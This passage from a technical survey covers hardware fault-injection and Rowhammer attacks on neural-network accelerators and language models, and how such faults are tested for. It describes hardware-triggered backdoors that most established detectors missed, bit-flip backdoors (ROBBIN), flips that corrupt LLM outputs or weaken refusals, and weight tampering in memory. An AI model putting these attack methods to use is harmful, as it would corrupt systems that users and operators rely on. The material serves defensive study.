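In a lasting collapse, accuracy fell from more than 70% to less than 5% and stayed there until the computer reloaded the model onto the stick. The stick kept returning answers without an error message. A crash is easier to handle because the computer can detect that no answer has arrived.

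Pulses did about as much damage when the stick was idle with a model already loaded. They must have changed something the stick stores between photographs, possibly weights, instructions or settings. Checking the model only while it is being loaded would miss such a fault.

Kučerák and colleagues recorded the full output after 22 of the collapses. In 12 of them, the network put every photograph in the same category, much like the accelerator in the proton beam whose output was "bird". The category differed between collapses even though the pulse was the same, so the pulses could make the network fail but gave no control over its output.

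Sensitive spots were hard to find. When the researchers aimed at 2,750 random points before classification began, only three pulses caused a clear collapse. They tested only one stick, and another might have sensitive spots elsewhere or react differently. They suggest that choosing a different network could make a device more reliable, but results from one spot on one stick are weak evidence for ranking networks. Of the three networks, VGG-11 crashed most often when the pulse came during classification and least often when the stick was idle, and the researchers have not confirmed why.

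### Faults that trigger a planted backdoor

A network with a backdoor works normally until a hidden trigger, usually a small pattern in the input, makes it give the answer an attacker wants. Hommes and colleagues used a hardware fault as the trigger instead. They found a fault that changed one internal value in the same way each time it succeeded, then prepared a network to react to that value. The attack does not change the input image, and the same fault has no noticeable effect on a network without the backdoor.

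The backdoor was tested on a common type of microcontroller, with one network that classified handwritten digits and others that classified small photographs into 10 categories. Electromagnetic pulses produced the intended fault in 6% to 34% of attempts, depending on the target. Voltage glitches did so in 32% of attempts aimed at the input image and in practically all attempts aimed at the network's layers. Whenever the intended fault occurred, the backdoor worked.

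A low success rate matters less if the attacker can keep trying. For one target, 13% of the pulses worked. If each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or 75%, and the researchers measured 76%. Repeated attempts would be realistic against a camera pointed at the same scene for a while, but of little use against a device that produces its output only once.

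The researchers also ran four established backdoor detectors on the networks. The table gives the number of detectors that found the backdoor:

| Location of the trigger | Handwritten digits | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| First layer | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Second layer | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Three of the four detectors assume that the trigger is in the input, which makes this result less surprising. When the researchers let one of them inject the fault during its tests, it found the backdoor almost perfectly but also rejected nearly all harmless images. A better detector may be possible, but its designers would have to know roughly which faults to expect.

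The attack requires someone to tamper with the network before the owner installs it, and someone to be next to the device later. The researchers also changed the microcontroller's program to signal when the targeted step began. An attacker would have to work out the timing without this signal, which the researchers consider harder but still feasible.

### Controllers that keep learning

Most networks stop learning before anyone uses them, so a fault during one answer is often gone by the next. Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, studied controllers that continue to learn from rewards while they work. In its simplest form, Q-learning uses a table instead of a neural network. Each cell Q(s, a) estimates how much reward will follow from taking action a in situation s. After each action, the controller updates the cell:

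Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′))

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new situation and max Q(s′, a′) is the best value available there. The learning rate α and the discount γ are numbers between 0 and 1.

With α = 0.1, each update keeps 90% of the old value, so a finite error of 100 in one cell shrinks to less than 1 after 44 updates of that cell, ignoring any error that comes back from other cells. An infinite value doesn't shrink, because 90% of infinity is still infinity, and the maximum in the formula copies it into the cells of situations that lead to this one.

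Slooff and colleagues used a microcontroller to control the traffic lights at a simulated crossing and disturbed its supply voltage until one infinite value appeared in its table of stored values. Total waiting time rose from about 133 to 19,500 seconds, and the average queue grew from 7 vehicles to 35. The infinity spread to only about 4% of the table, but those entries covered situations that the jammed crossing kept returning to, and the controller did not recover during the experiment. Rejecting infinite values before storing them would probably have prevented this failure.

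One search tried 4,520 voltage glitches in each of two situations while the traffic controller was choosing an action, with the table fixed. At least 99% crashed the device, and none changed the choice. In a simpler test, a small grid game with four possible moves, some glitches did force a particular move. The researchers think the traffic controller may be harder to manipulate because it has only two actions and so makes just one comparison.

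They also tested a version for the grid game that replaces the table with a small neural network. In the worst trials, a glitch during learning turned all 340 weights into "not a number", the code computers use for an undefined result. Glitches were far less effective while the trained network was choosing a move. A broad search produced a wrong move in 0.44% of trials.

In one test on the traffic controller, a variant with three copies of the table corrected all 72 faults that glitches caused. Another 128 glitches halted the device, so an attacker could still stop the lights from working. The copies also share some inputs, so a wrong reward would enter all three.

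### From microcontrollers to data centers

Experiments on microcontrollers are directly relevant to a wearable seizure detector, which might well use one, but it is much less clear what they show about data-center chips. Tajik and Ganji argue that specialized accelerators are about as vulnerable as other processors because they use the same kind of silicon logic. That is plausible for the underlying physics, but a fault's effect on a network's output also depends on how the chip organizes the computation.

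A microcontroller does one or two multiplications at a time, while a data-center chip does thousands, so a laser that disturbs one of the chip's multipliers would affect a smaller share of a large network. Hommes and colleagues report that even on a microcontroller, early laser experiments needed 5 to 15 faults to change an answer, and that the attack worked less well as networks grew. But clock and voltage glitches are more dangerous on parallel chips, because they can disturb all the multipliers at once. Ordoñez and Yang calculate that their FPGA accelerator has up to 4,096 intermediate results in progress at a time.

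Access is a bigger obstacle, because outsiders can't easily hold a coil over a chip in a guarded building. They would have to cause the fault through software or through hardware they share with the victim. Ordoñez and Yang cite a 2021 attack in which software lowered the supply voltage of Nvidia GPUs and reduced a network's accuracy by around 70%. This attack is closer to data center conditions than any of the microcontroller experiments, but the attacker had to know the network completely.

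### Neighbours on a shared FPGA

Customers who share an FPGA have separate regions of the chip. Their data lines may be fully isolated, but their circuits draw current from the same supply. The voltage lost on the way to the circuits is

V_drop = I × R + L × dI/dt

The supply voltage on a chip drops by IR + L(dI/dt), where I is the current, R and L are the resistance and inductance of the power wiring, and dI/dt is how fast the current changes. A circuit that suddenly draws a lot of current makes both terms large. The voltage then dips for every user of the chip, and another user's logic may miss its clock edge. On a shared cloud chip, the attacker needs only an account with the cloud company.

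In *DeepStrike* (Luo, Gongye and colleagues, 2021), an attacker's circuit that caused voltage dips used about 15% of a small FPGA's logic. The victim network recognized handwritten digits with 96% accuracy. The attacker didn't know the weights but could tell which layer was running from small changes in the voltage. Thousands of dips during the second layer lowered accuracy by up to 14%, while dips at random times lowered it much less.

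Boutros and colleagues attacked an accelerator on a much larger FPGA while it classified ImageNet photographs. At the clock speed that the design software considered safe, its accuracy didn't fall, even when the strongest attacking circuit had a region covering almost half of the chip. Design software leaves a safety margin, which in this case was wide enough for the accelerator to run 18% to 31% faster without losing accuracy. In the timing example at the start, a clock period of 1.2 nanoseconds instead of 1 would give the slowed logic enough time to finish. The two studies used different chips, networks and circuits, so they don't show how much of the difference in results comes from the margin, but they suggest that using up the margin to gain speed reduces protection against these attacks.

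*Deep-Dup* (2020) describes voltage attacks that corrupt weights as they travel from external memory to an FPGA accelerator, either to lower overall accuracy or to cause errors the attacker chooses. Boutros and colleagues point out that such attacks don't work on accelerators that keep their weights on the chip.

Cloud companies check customers' designs and reject circuits that obviously exist to waste power. Xu, Meschkov and colleagues (2026), in *PWNN*, got past the standard design checks with a working neural network. It behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but special inputs make many of its gates switch at once, which lowers the voltage. This caused timing faults in a neighbouring encryption circuit and a simple adder. The researchers didn't attack another neural network, so the effect on a victim network's accuracy is unknown.

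It is also uncertain how many customers face this risk. A customer renting a whole FPGA has no other customer on the chip who could cause these voltage dips. Boutros and colleagues wrote in 2020 that cloud companies rented each FPGA to one customer at a time, and that sharing was still a proposal. Xu and colleagues describe current cloud services as shared, but ran their own experiments on development boards.

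## Bit flips in memory

A flipped bit in a stored weight can affect every output until someone reloads the model, whereas a timing fault often spoils a single calculation. The harm from a flipped bit depends mainly on the bit's position and the number format.

### Sign, exponent and mantissa

Developers usually train networks with floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation. One bit stores the sign, several bits store the exponent, which sets the size of the number, and the rest store its digits, called the mantissa:

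value = (−1)^s × 1.m × 2^(e − bias)

Here s is the sign bit, m stands for the mantissa bits and e is the stored exponent. The bias is 127 in the 32-bit format FP32 and 15 in the 16-bit format FP16.

A weight of 0.75 equals 1.5 × 2⁻¹, so FP32 stores its exponent as 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the first of these bits raises the exponent to 254, and the weight becomes 1.5 × 2¹²⁷. FP16 has only five exponent bits, so the same flip raises the exponent from 14 to 30 and the weight to 1.5 × 2¹⁵. The third format in the table, bfloat16, has 16 bits in total but as many exponent bits as FP32.

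| Bit of 0.75 that flips | FP16 | bfloat16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Top exponent bit | 49,152 | 2.6 × 10³⁸ | 2.6 × 10³⁸ |
| Last exponent bit | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Top mantissa bit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Last mantissa bit | 0.7505 | 0.7539 | 0.75000006 |

A weight of 49,152 dominates the sum it belongs to. If the other products in the sum are between −1 and 1, a few hundred of them can't outweigh it, and the next layer receives a number almost unrelated to the input. A bit whose flip alone badly damages the output is called a critical bit.

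The top exponent bit is 0 in every weight with a magnitude below 2, and most weights are much smaller than that. The dangerous flip is therefore nearly always from 0 to 1. Flipping that bit from 1 to 0 can only affect a weight with a magnitude of 2 or more, and it makes that weight tiny.

Many accelerators use 8-bit integers instead. In a signed integer, the top bit counts as −128, so flipping it turns 37 (00100101) into 37 − 128 = −91 (10100101). The chip multiplies each integer by a scale factor, which designers usually choose so that the largest weight in a table is stored as 127. If the largest weight is 2.54, each integer step represents 0.02, and the flip changes the weight from 0.74 to −1.82. One flip can change a weight by at most 128 steps, which is about the size of the largest weight. Floating-point weights have no such limit, which probably explains why Breier and colleagues found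 8-bit integers more resistant to a single fault in their 2026 electromagnetic experiments.

### How Rowhammer works

DRAM stores bits as charge in rows of cells, and the chip has to open a whole row to read one bit. Each time it opens and closes a row, it electrically disturbs nearby rows, and their cells leak charge slightly faster. The regular refresh normally restores the lost charge. But a program that opens the same rows thousands of times between two refreshes can drain a nearby cell so far that the chip misreads it. The next refresh then writes the wrong value back at full strength.

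Newer memory tends to be easier to disturb. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites measurements in which the number of row openings needed to cause a first bit flip fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 10,000 in its successor, DDR4. Many memory chips detect rows that are opened unusually often and refresh the neighbouring rows early. But these chips can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers have found ways to overload the tracking.

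A disturbed cell loses charge. A charge stands for 1 in some cells and 0 in others, so a given cell usually flips in only one direction. Small manufacturing differences determine which cells are weak, and the pattern differs in every chip.

The attacker can flip bits in the victim's weights without permission to read or change the victim's data. To do this, the attacker has to run a program that uses the same memory, and the weights have to end up in a row with cells that flip easily.

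### What error correction catches

Memory with an error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra check bits along with the data. A toy version with eight bits shows how the usual kind works. Positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold data, and positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits. Each check bit makes the number of 1s even in one group of positions:

- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
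- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

The eighth bit makes the number of 1s even across all eight positions. When the memory reads the data, it repeats the checks. The numbers of the failed checks add up to the position of the flipped bit, so a flip in position 6 makes checks 2 and 4 fail.

| Flipped positions | Broken checks | Number of 1s overall | Response of the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
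| 6 | 2 and 4 | Odd | Repairs position 6 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 and 4 | Even | Reports an error it can't repair |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 1, 2 and 4 | Odd | Flips position 7, which was correct |

Three flips give the same check result as a single flip in position 7, so the memory flips that bit too. This leaves four wrong bits, and the memory records a successful repair. Engineers call this type of code SECDED, for "single error correction, double error detection". It protects each small block of data separately, so it can correct a thousand flips if each is in a different block, but three flips in one block can leave the data corrupted.

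Error-correcting code (ECC) is optional on the workstation GPUs that researchers have attacked. Lin and colleagues found that it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% on one card, an Nvidia RTX A6000. It also takes up about 6.5% of the memory.

### GPUHammer: one flip, no accuracy

GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of a separate graphics card. On an A6000 with ECC off, the researchers found eight bit flips in the four memory banks they tested (a bank is a section of memory that works independently). They then used four of these flips, all from 0 to 1, to attack five ImageNet classifiers with FP16 weights.

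Two of the cells lined up with the top exponent bit of a weight. A single flip in either cell reduced ResNet50's accuracy from 80.3% to less than 0.1%, about the same as guessing among 1,000 categories, and the other four networks did just as badly. The other two cells lined up with mantissa bits, and when they flipped, no network lost as much as 0.1 percentage points.

These are the worst results from 50 attempts with each cell. Between attempts, the researchers shifted the network in memory so that the cell held part of a different weight. The damage depended little on luck, however. With one of the two harmful cells, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of the accuracy on average. *Terminal Brain Damage*, an earlier simulation study that Lin and colleagues cite, found that almost half of all weights are vulnerable to this kind of flip.

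Shifting the network changes which weight a cell holds, but not which bit of the weight. An FP16 weight takes up two bytes and starts at an even-numbered byte, so a cell that lines up with a mantissa bit in one weight does so in every weight. The same attack did little damage to FP32 networks, because none of the eight cells lined up with their top exponent bit. Another card, or a longer search on the same one, could well turn up a suitable cell, so this result doesn't show that FP32 is safer.

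The experiment also assumed that the attacker and victim take turns on one GPU, and that the memory manager reuses freed memory predictably. ECC would have corrected all eight flips, and Nvidia recommended switching it on.

### GPUThor: enough flips to defeat ECC

In August 2026 the same team, with one new member, published a much stronger attack. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, tested four Nvidia workstation cards of the Ampere generation. The best earlier attack had produced 758 flips per gigabyte on the A6000. With ECC off, GPUThor produced these numbers:

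| Card | Flips per gigabyte | Flips found in four banks | Blocks with two flips | Blocks with three flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 18,192 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 18,756 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 94,389 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 57,247 | 53 | 0 |

Nvidia's ECC seems to protect memory in blocks of 16 bytes. Even on the A5000, more than 99% of the flips were the only one in their block, so ECC would have corrected them, but the remaining flips can be enough for an attacker.

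The researchers then switched ECC on and attacked the A6000 again. In four banks, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, about one per hour. Each one stops every program on the card and forces a reset. Lin and colleagues estimate that a cloud machine under constant attack would be out of service for about 5.5 hours a day. After nine such errors in one bank, which took less than 18 hours, the card reported itself as defective.

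As in the toy example, ECC mishandled one block with three flipped bits. It flipped a fourth bit, recorded the error as corrected and let the program continue with the wrong data. The same kind of error in a stored weight would trigger no warning.

The detected errors were also dangerous, because the card keeps running programs for up to 10 milliseconds after it detects an error, and those programs can use the corrupted data. The researchers took control of the host computer with ECC on by flipping bits in the tables that determine which memory a program may use. This attack took four days to prepare on a card that no one else was using. The researchers demonstrated crashes and takeovers, not damage to neural networks, but an attacker who controls the memory can rewrite a network's weights directly, without needing to flip a critical bit.

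The experiments tested only one of the four cards with ECC on, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes takeovers of all four with ECC on. The other three were rented from a cloud company that didn't let customers switch ECC on, so the only evidence for them is the number of double and triple flips with ECC off. This evidence is strong for the A5000, but for the A4000 and A4500 it suggests occasional crashes and not silent errors.

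Nvidia has not published how its ECC works. Lin and colleagues conclude from the pattern of errors that it uses 8 check bits for every 128 bits of data, one fewer than a complete SECDED code needs. If they are right, the ECC would also mistake some double flips for single ones and report them as corrected, and silent errors could be more common than the single case on the A6000 suggests.

### Nvidia's response and other types of memory

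The researchers told Nvidia about GPUThor in April 2026, and Nvidia issued a security notice on 21 August. According to The Next Web, Nvidia advises customers in the notice to use ECC together with IOMMU isolation, which limits which parts of the host's memory a graphics card can access. It also recommends monitoring error reports and restricting programs from untrusted sources. The researchers also advise against sharing a GPU between customers who don't trust each other.

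Isolation makes the attack harder but not impossible. Lin and colleagues used the triple flip to take over the host computer even with isolation on, though they found only one such flip, compared with 26 usable double flips. A full solution would need stronger error correction or better Rowhammer protection in future memory chips, so owners of these cards can't expect a software update to provide it.

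All four cards use GDDR6 memory. Nvidia reports no flips on cards with GDDR6X or HBM2e, a stacked memory, and the researchers found none on HBM or GDDR7. These results are weak evidence of safety, because the access patterns tested may not suit those types of memory. GPUHammer produced no flips on the A100, a data-center GPU with HBM2e, but the researchers couldn't tell whether its memory cells are stronger, its protection is better or its built-in error correction was hiding single flips. On ordinary computers, attackers have caused flips in DDR5 memory despite built-in error correction.

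HBM also comes in several generations, and The Next Web doesn't specify which the researchers tested. The publication reports that part of the GPUThor attack might still work on the A100, which uses similar ECC, and that Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied this. It is therefore still unclear whether the GPUs that run most large AI models are vulnerable.

### Ideal targets and real flips

Many studies of bit flips are simulations in which the attacker may flip any bit, but far fewer bits can be flipped in real memory. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement that only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable to Rowhammer. It compares this with earlier designs for planting backdoors by flipping bits. For ResNet-20, a small image classifier, one design requires 84 particular flips and another requires 12.

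Software stores weights in memory pages of 4 kilobytes, or 32,768 bits. If 0.05% of the cells are weak, a page contains about 16 of them. To flip a particular bit, an attacker must place its page so that the bit falls on a weak cell, which happens in about one location in 2,000. The other 15 or so weak cells in that location also flip if they hold the right value. A simulation that flips only the chosen bit omits these extra flips, even though one of them in an exponent can ruin the network and expose the attack.

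ROBBIN starts from a map of the weak cells in a particular memory chip. It places the weights so that all the resulting flips, including those another attacker would consider accidental, together create a backdoor. Roy and colleagues tested it on three DDR4 chips, using two networks that sort small photographs into 10 categories, with weights stored as either FP32 or 8-bit integers. The networks gave the attacker's chosen answer for close to 90% of images with the trigger, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 83%.

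ROBBIN shows that precise attacks are possible despite the limits of real memory, but the attacker has to know the network, share a machine with the victim, map that machine's memory in advance and control where in memory the weights go. The map works only on that machine, so the attack suits a service that runs the same model on the same computer for a long time. The owner might also notice the lower accuracy, since networks of this kind normally get about 90% of such photographs right.

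### Single flips in language models

A language model with 7 billion 8-bit weights has 56 billion bits, too many to test one by one. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, November 2026) compared five published methods for choosing which bits to test. Two of them, DNL and 1-DNL, work from the weights or random inputs. The other three, GDF, AB and PBS, run real text through the model to find highly influential weights.

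The researchers used each method to choose 64 bits in each of three models: Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. They flipped one bit at a time, measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions with four options, and restored the model after each test. They then flipped the same bits in nine vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Each of these contains one of the three language models, usually with weights changed by further training. The table gives the number of flips, out of 64, that cut a model's accuracy by at least half. A range means the number differed between vision-language models.

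| Method | Llama-2 | Vision models with Llama-2 | Gemma-2 | Vision models with Gemma-2 | Mistral | Vision models with Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1-DNL | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 9–12 |
| GDF | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AB | 1 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 62–63 |
| PBS | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5–6 | 44 | 33–46 |

Most of the damage carried over to the vision-language models, although the researchers never searched those models for weak points. Anyone can download the underlying language models, so an attacker could search one for critical bits and then flip those bits in a different product built on it.

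However, the jump from 1 to 64 for Llama-2 is misleading. Llama-2 answered 47.1% of the questions correctly before any flip, and guessing among four options gives 25%. A flip that left the model purely guessing would therefore reduce its accuracy by only 47% and wouldn't count in the table. The questions about pictures were open-ended, so a broken model scored close to zero. By a second measure, Llama-2 was already badly damaged. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words it is choosing among, was 8.4 before the flips and rose above 1,000 after 61 of the 64 AB flips.

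A bit flip can also damage a model without lowering its accuracy much. At least 14 of the PBS flips made Llama-2 give the same answer, usually "A", to more than half of the questions, yet the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. Other flips made models answer with only a line break, which a user would notice at once.

All these flips were in 8-bit integers, so the limit on the size of an error doesn't protect a language model from a well-chosen flip. One reason may be that a single unusually large weight raises the scale factor for its whole table, so flipping the top bit of any other weight in the table produces an error about as large as that weight. Gemma-2 withstood the flips best. Wang and colleagues suspect that it has fewer extreme activations, but they haven't tested this. All three models are small and old by current standards.

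The researchers changed the bits in software and left open whether Rowhammer could flip them. In the GPUThor results, about 0.004% of the bits flipped on the A5000, the most vulnerable card. If the weak cells are spread evenly, the chance that at least one of 64 chosen bits lies on such a cell is roughly 0.3%. An attacker who can shift the model in memory, as in GPUHammer, gets many more chances.

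Some flips leave answers mostly intact but make them much longer. In *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each word to a few of many small subnetworks. A handful of these subnetworks are mainly responsible for ending an answer. Keeping the model from using them made answers up to 87 times as long, and many stopped only at the length limit. Customers who pay by the word would pay more for these answers. Flips can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. Besides weights, attackers can target other data in the same memory, such as cached prompts.

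### Altered weights without bit flips

The AI hardware hack that Lyngaas reported in October 2026, a demonstration by the security company Eclypsium, seems to have involved no physical disturbance. According to Eclypsium's report, quoted in International Business Times' *AI Models Could Be Compromised Into Delivering Misinformation, Research Finds* (2026), "a sufficiently privileged component" can change a model after it has passed its checks and is in memory. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, lists firmware, the operating system and graphics drivers among the possible entry points.

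An attacker who controls software with permission to write to memory can overwrite weights directly. The attacker can set any number of weights to any value, without relying on weak memory cells. ECC doesn't prevent this, because the memory calculates new check bits for whatever a program writes.

In one demonstration, altered weights made a model give a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, a model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. According to 何 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, the attack takes less than a minute, and two independent experts on hardware security supported the findings. Eclypsium sells products that protect this kind of infrastructure, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the danger.

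Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) names Nvidia as a partner in the demonstration, but an Nvidia spokesperson played down the risk, saying that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong protection of memory access blocks this kind of attack. The reply is reasonable as long as the protection holds and the attacker doesn't control the software that enforces it. GPUThor is a reason for caution, because on the A6000 it used bit flips to get around memory protection and gain the kind of access that Eclypsium's attack starts from. Checking a model's file before loading it doesn't help against either attack. Checksums on the weights in memory could reveal the change if the attacker can't tamper with the program that compares them.

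## How a fault-injection test is designed and run

Experiments that disturb neural-network chips follow much the same procedure, even when their equipment is very different. Researchers decide which faults to consider, cause some of them, and compare the chip's outputs with those of an undisturbed run. Engineers use the same procedure to test how well a chip tolerates natural faults.

### The procedure

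Suppose a tester wants to know how bit flips in the stored weights would affect the seizure detector. The test has six steps:

1. State the fault model, which specifies the faults that the test covers. Here, one randomly chosen bit of one weight flips before the detector processes a recording.
2. Process all the recordings without any fault, and save every score and every alarm. This is the golden run.
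3. Flip one bit and process one recording, also chosen at random.
4. Compare the result with the golden run and classify it.
5. Reload the correct weights, choose a new bit and a new recording, and repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.
6. Report how often each outcome occurred, with an interval that shows the uncertainty.

For the fourth step, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) sort faults into three main classes in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*. A fault can have no effect on the output, stop the program, or change the output without any error message. They divide the last class into tolerable errors, which change some numbers but not the network's decision, and critical errors, which change the decision. A chip that hangs doesn't report it, so they used one timer to restart the program if it stopped responding and another to switch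 the whole computer off and on again.

The result of 9,604 injections into the seizure detector might look like this:

| Outcome | Injections | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 8,500 | 88.5% | 87.9–89.1% |
| Score changed, same decision | 700 | 7.3% | 6.8–7.8% |
| Wrong decision | 192 | 2.0% | 1.7–2.3% |
| Crash or hang | 212 | 2.2% | 1.9–2.5% |

These shares describe what happens after a fault, not how often faults occur. If the detector's memory had 100 bit flips per billion hours of use, the 2.0% share would mean about two wrong decisions in that time.

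The choice of fault model can determine the result before the test is run. *AFarePart*, for example, covers only the four lowest bits of 16-bit numbers and flips each with a set probability, such as 20%. Even if all four flip, the number changes by at most 15 steps in a range of 65,536. The justification is that low-bit faults are more common in low-power chips, but a good result in this test doesn't show how faults in higher bits would affect the network. The electromagnetic faults in the Neural Compute Stick clearly affected higher bits too.

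Most testers inject one fault per run, because natural faults are so rare that two will hardly ever coincide, but testing a circuit this way can take too long. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026) describes tests of a network that helps the Belle II particle physics experiment decide which collisions to record. Testing each of the circuit's 211,245 signals in a separate run would have taken about 488 days, even with many simulations running in parallel. The researchers instead injected several faults per run at random times, with an average of one fault in the time the circuit takes to process an input. Having several faults in a run makes it hard to tell which one caused a failure, so they injected faults into one part of the circuit at a time.

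A golden run is useful only if the computation is repeatable. A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding then changes the last digits. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) had to switch off several speed optimizations to get identical results from identical training runs at Meta.

### Software, simulated circuits, FPGAs and real chips

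The quickest way to inject a fault is to change a number in the program that runs the network. This needs no special hardware, and engineers can do it before the chip exists. But changing a number in a program doesn't exactly reproduce a flipped bit in a circuit. If a bit flips in a register that holds a weight just as the chip multiplies that weight by zero, the fault has no effect. A flipped control signal can corrupt a whole column of results.

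To include such effects, testers can simulate the circuit from its register-transfer level (RTL) description, the code that specifies what every register stores at each clock tick. Simulating a whole chip this way is very slow. In *ENFOR-SA*, Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026) needed 1 hour and 16 minutes to simulate the first layer of ResNet50 on a chip with an 8-by-8 grid of multipliers. Simulating only the grid with their tool took 5.9 seconds. For injection tests, the tool simulates only the small piece of the multiplication that contains the fault, while ordinary software computes the rest of the network. Tests of ten image classifiers took 9.9 hours per network on average with this method, compared with 9.6 hours for injection purely in software.

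Tonetto and colleagues found that 2.98% of the faults they injected in software changed the network's answer, compared with 0.55% of those injected in the simulated circuit. The gap was widest for DeiT-T, a small transformer, at 9.95% in software and 0.91% in the circuit.

| Where the tester injects | Current tools | Speed and cost | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the network's program | PyTorchFI, TensorFI, MRFI | Fast and cheap | Low, because the faults bypass the circuit |
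| Single instructions | NVBitFI for Nvidia GPUs, LLTFI | Fairly fast; LLTFI adds 68% to the running time on average | Medium, because many circuits stay out of reach |
| Simulated circuit | ENFOR-SA, HDFIT, SiFI-AI, CERN's tool for the cocotb test system | From hours to centuries of computing time | High, but the tester needs the chip's design |
| FPGA | Programs that alter the chip's stored data | Fast once the design is on the FPGA | High if the product itself uses an FPGA |
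| Physical chip | Particle beams, lasers, voltage, clock and electromagnetic equipment | Expensive and hard to repeat | Highest, but the cause of an error often stays unknown |

The most detailed simulations reproduce every logic gate. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports a campaign of this kind on a data-center-class GPU design, which took more than three million hours of simulator time. Some faults turned results into zero, infinity or "not a number". Most results with flipped bits had more than one, and the errors formed regular patterns across neighbouring results. Many software tests model a fault as a single random bit flip, which describes these errors poorly.

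Testers can inject faults into a working circuit on an FPGA without a beam or a glitching device. *Emulated Integrity Replica* (2026), for example, describes a system that regularly reads back the data stored in an FPGA accelerator and compares it with a reference. The researchers corrupted the data between the readback and the comparison. This method is quick and repeatable, but it tests whether the comparison catches an error, not how the error would affect the network's outputs.

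Analog chips need different fault models because their errors are rarely flipped bits. Testers can use Read and colleagues' simulator to add errors either to single memory cells or to whole column sums, but not both, because the column-sum errors already include the cell errors.

### How many injections are enough?

Let p be the true share of faults that cause a failure. In n random injections, the number of failures varies from test to test with a variance of np(1 − p), so the measured share has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For large n, the measured share is within z standard deviations of the true one in 95% of tests if z = 1.96, and in 99% if z = 2.58. The margin of error is therefore

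e = z × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This formula assumes an unlimited number of possible faults. If there are only N and the tester never repeats one, the uncertainty is smaller, and it disappears when n reaches N. Statisticians account for this with an extra factor:

e² = z² × p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1)

Solving for n gives

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1)/(z² p(1 − p)))

Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues introduced this calculation in *Statistical Fault Injection* (2009) because earlier studies had injected random faults without stating how certain the results were.

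The tester doesn't know p before the test. The safe choice is p = 0.5, because p(1 − p) is then as large as it can be. With 95% confidence and a margin of 1 percentage point, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Possible faults (N) | Injections needed (n) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 906 |
| 10,000 | 4,900 |
| 1 million | 9,513 |
| 8 billion | 9,604 |

Once a model has more than about a million possible faults, their number barely affects how many injections a test needs. A model with 8 billion bits needs only about 1% more injections than one with a million. Testing one flipped weight on 1,000 recordings measures that fault's effect more precisely, but it counts as only one injection.

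A margin of 1 point is too wide when failures are rare. Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, in *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a measured failure rate of 0.16% with a margin of 5 points, which means the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 5.16%. Measuring a rate of 0.16% to within a tenth of its value takes about 240,000 injections. To save time, Ruospo and colleagues start with a small sample, estimate the rate, recalculate the margin, and add injections only until the margin is small enough. For MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, this cut the number of injections by about 90% for a target margin of 0.01 points.

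A sample that is large enough for the whole network can be far too small for its parts. In the earlier study *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues tested every possible stuck bit in the weights of ResNet-20. Testing all 17,174,144 faults took about 37 days. For the same network, the sample-size formula requires 16,625 random injections at 99% confidence. But only 27 of these fall in the first layer, which gives a margin of error of about 25 percentage points for that layer. To rank layers or bit positions, a tester has to calculate a separate sample size for each.

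Testers can keep these samples small by using what they know about the faults. A flip in the lowest bit of a 32-bit weight almost never changes the answer, so p is close to zero and a small sample is enough. In the earlier study, Ruospo and colleagues estimated p for each bit position from the size of the change a flip causes. This reduced the total from 4.9 million injections to 207,837, and the average error per layer was still under 0.1 points.

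Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, also take into account the number that the bit belongs to. For each layer and bit position, their program sorts the numbers into groups in which a flip has a similar effect. The number of injections into group k is proportional to

W_k × √(r_k(1 − r_k))

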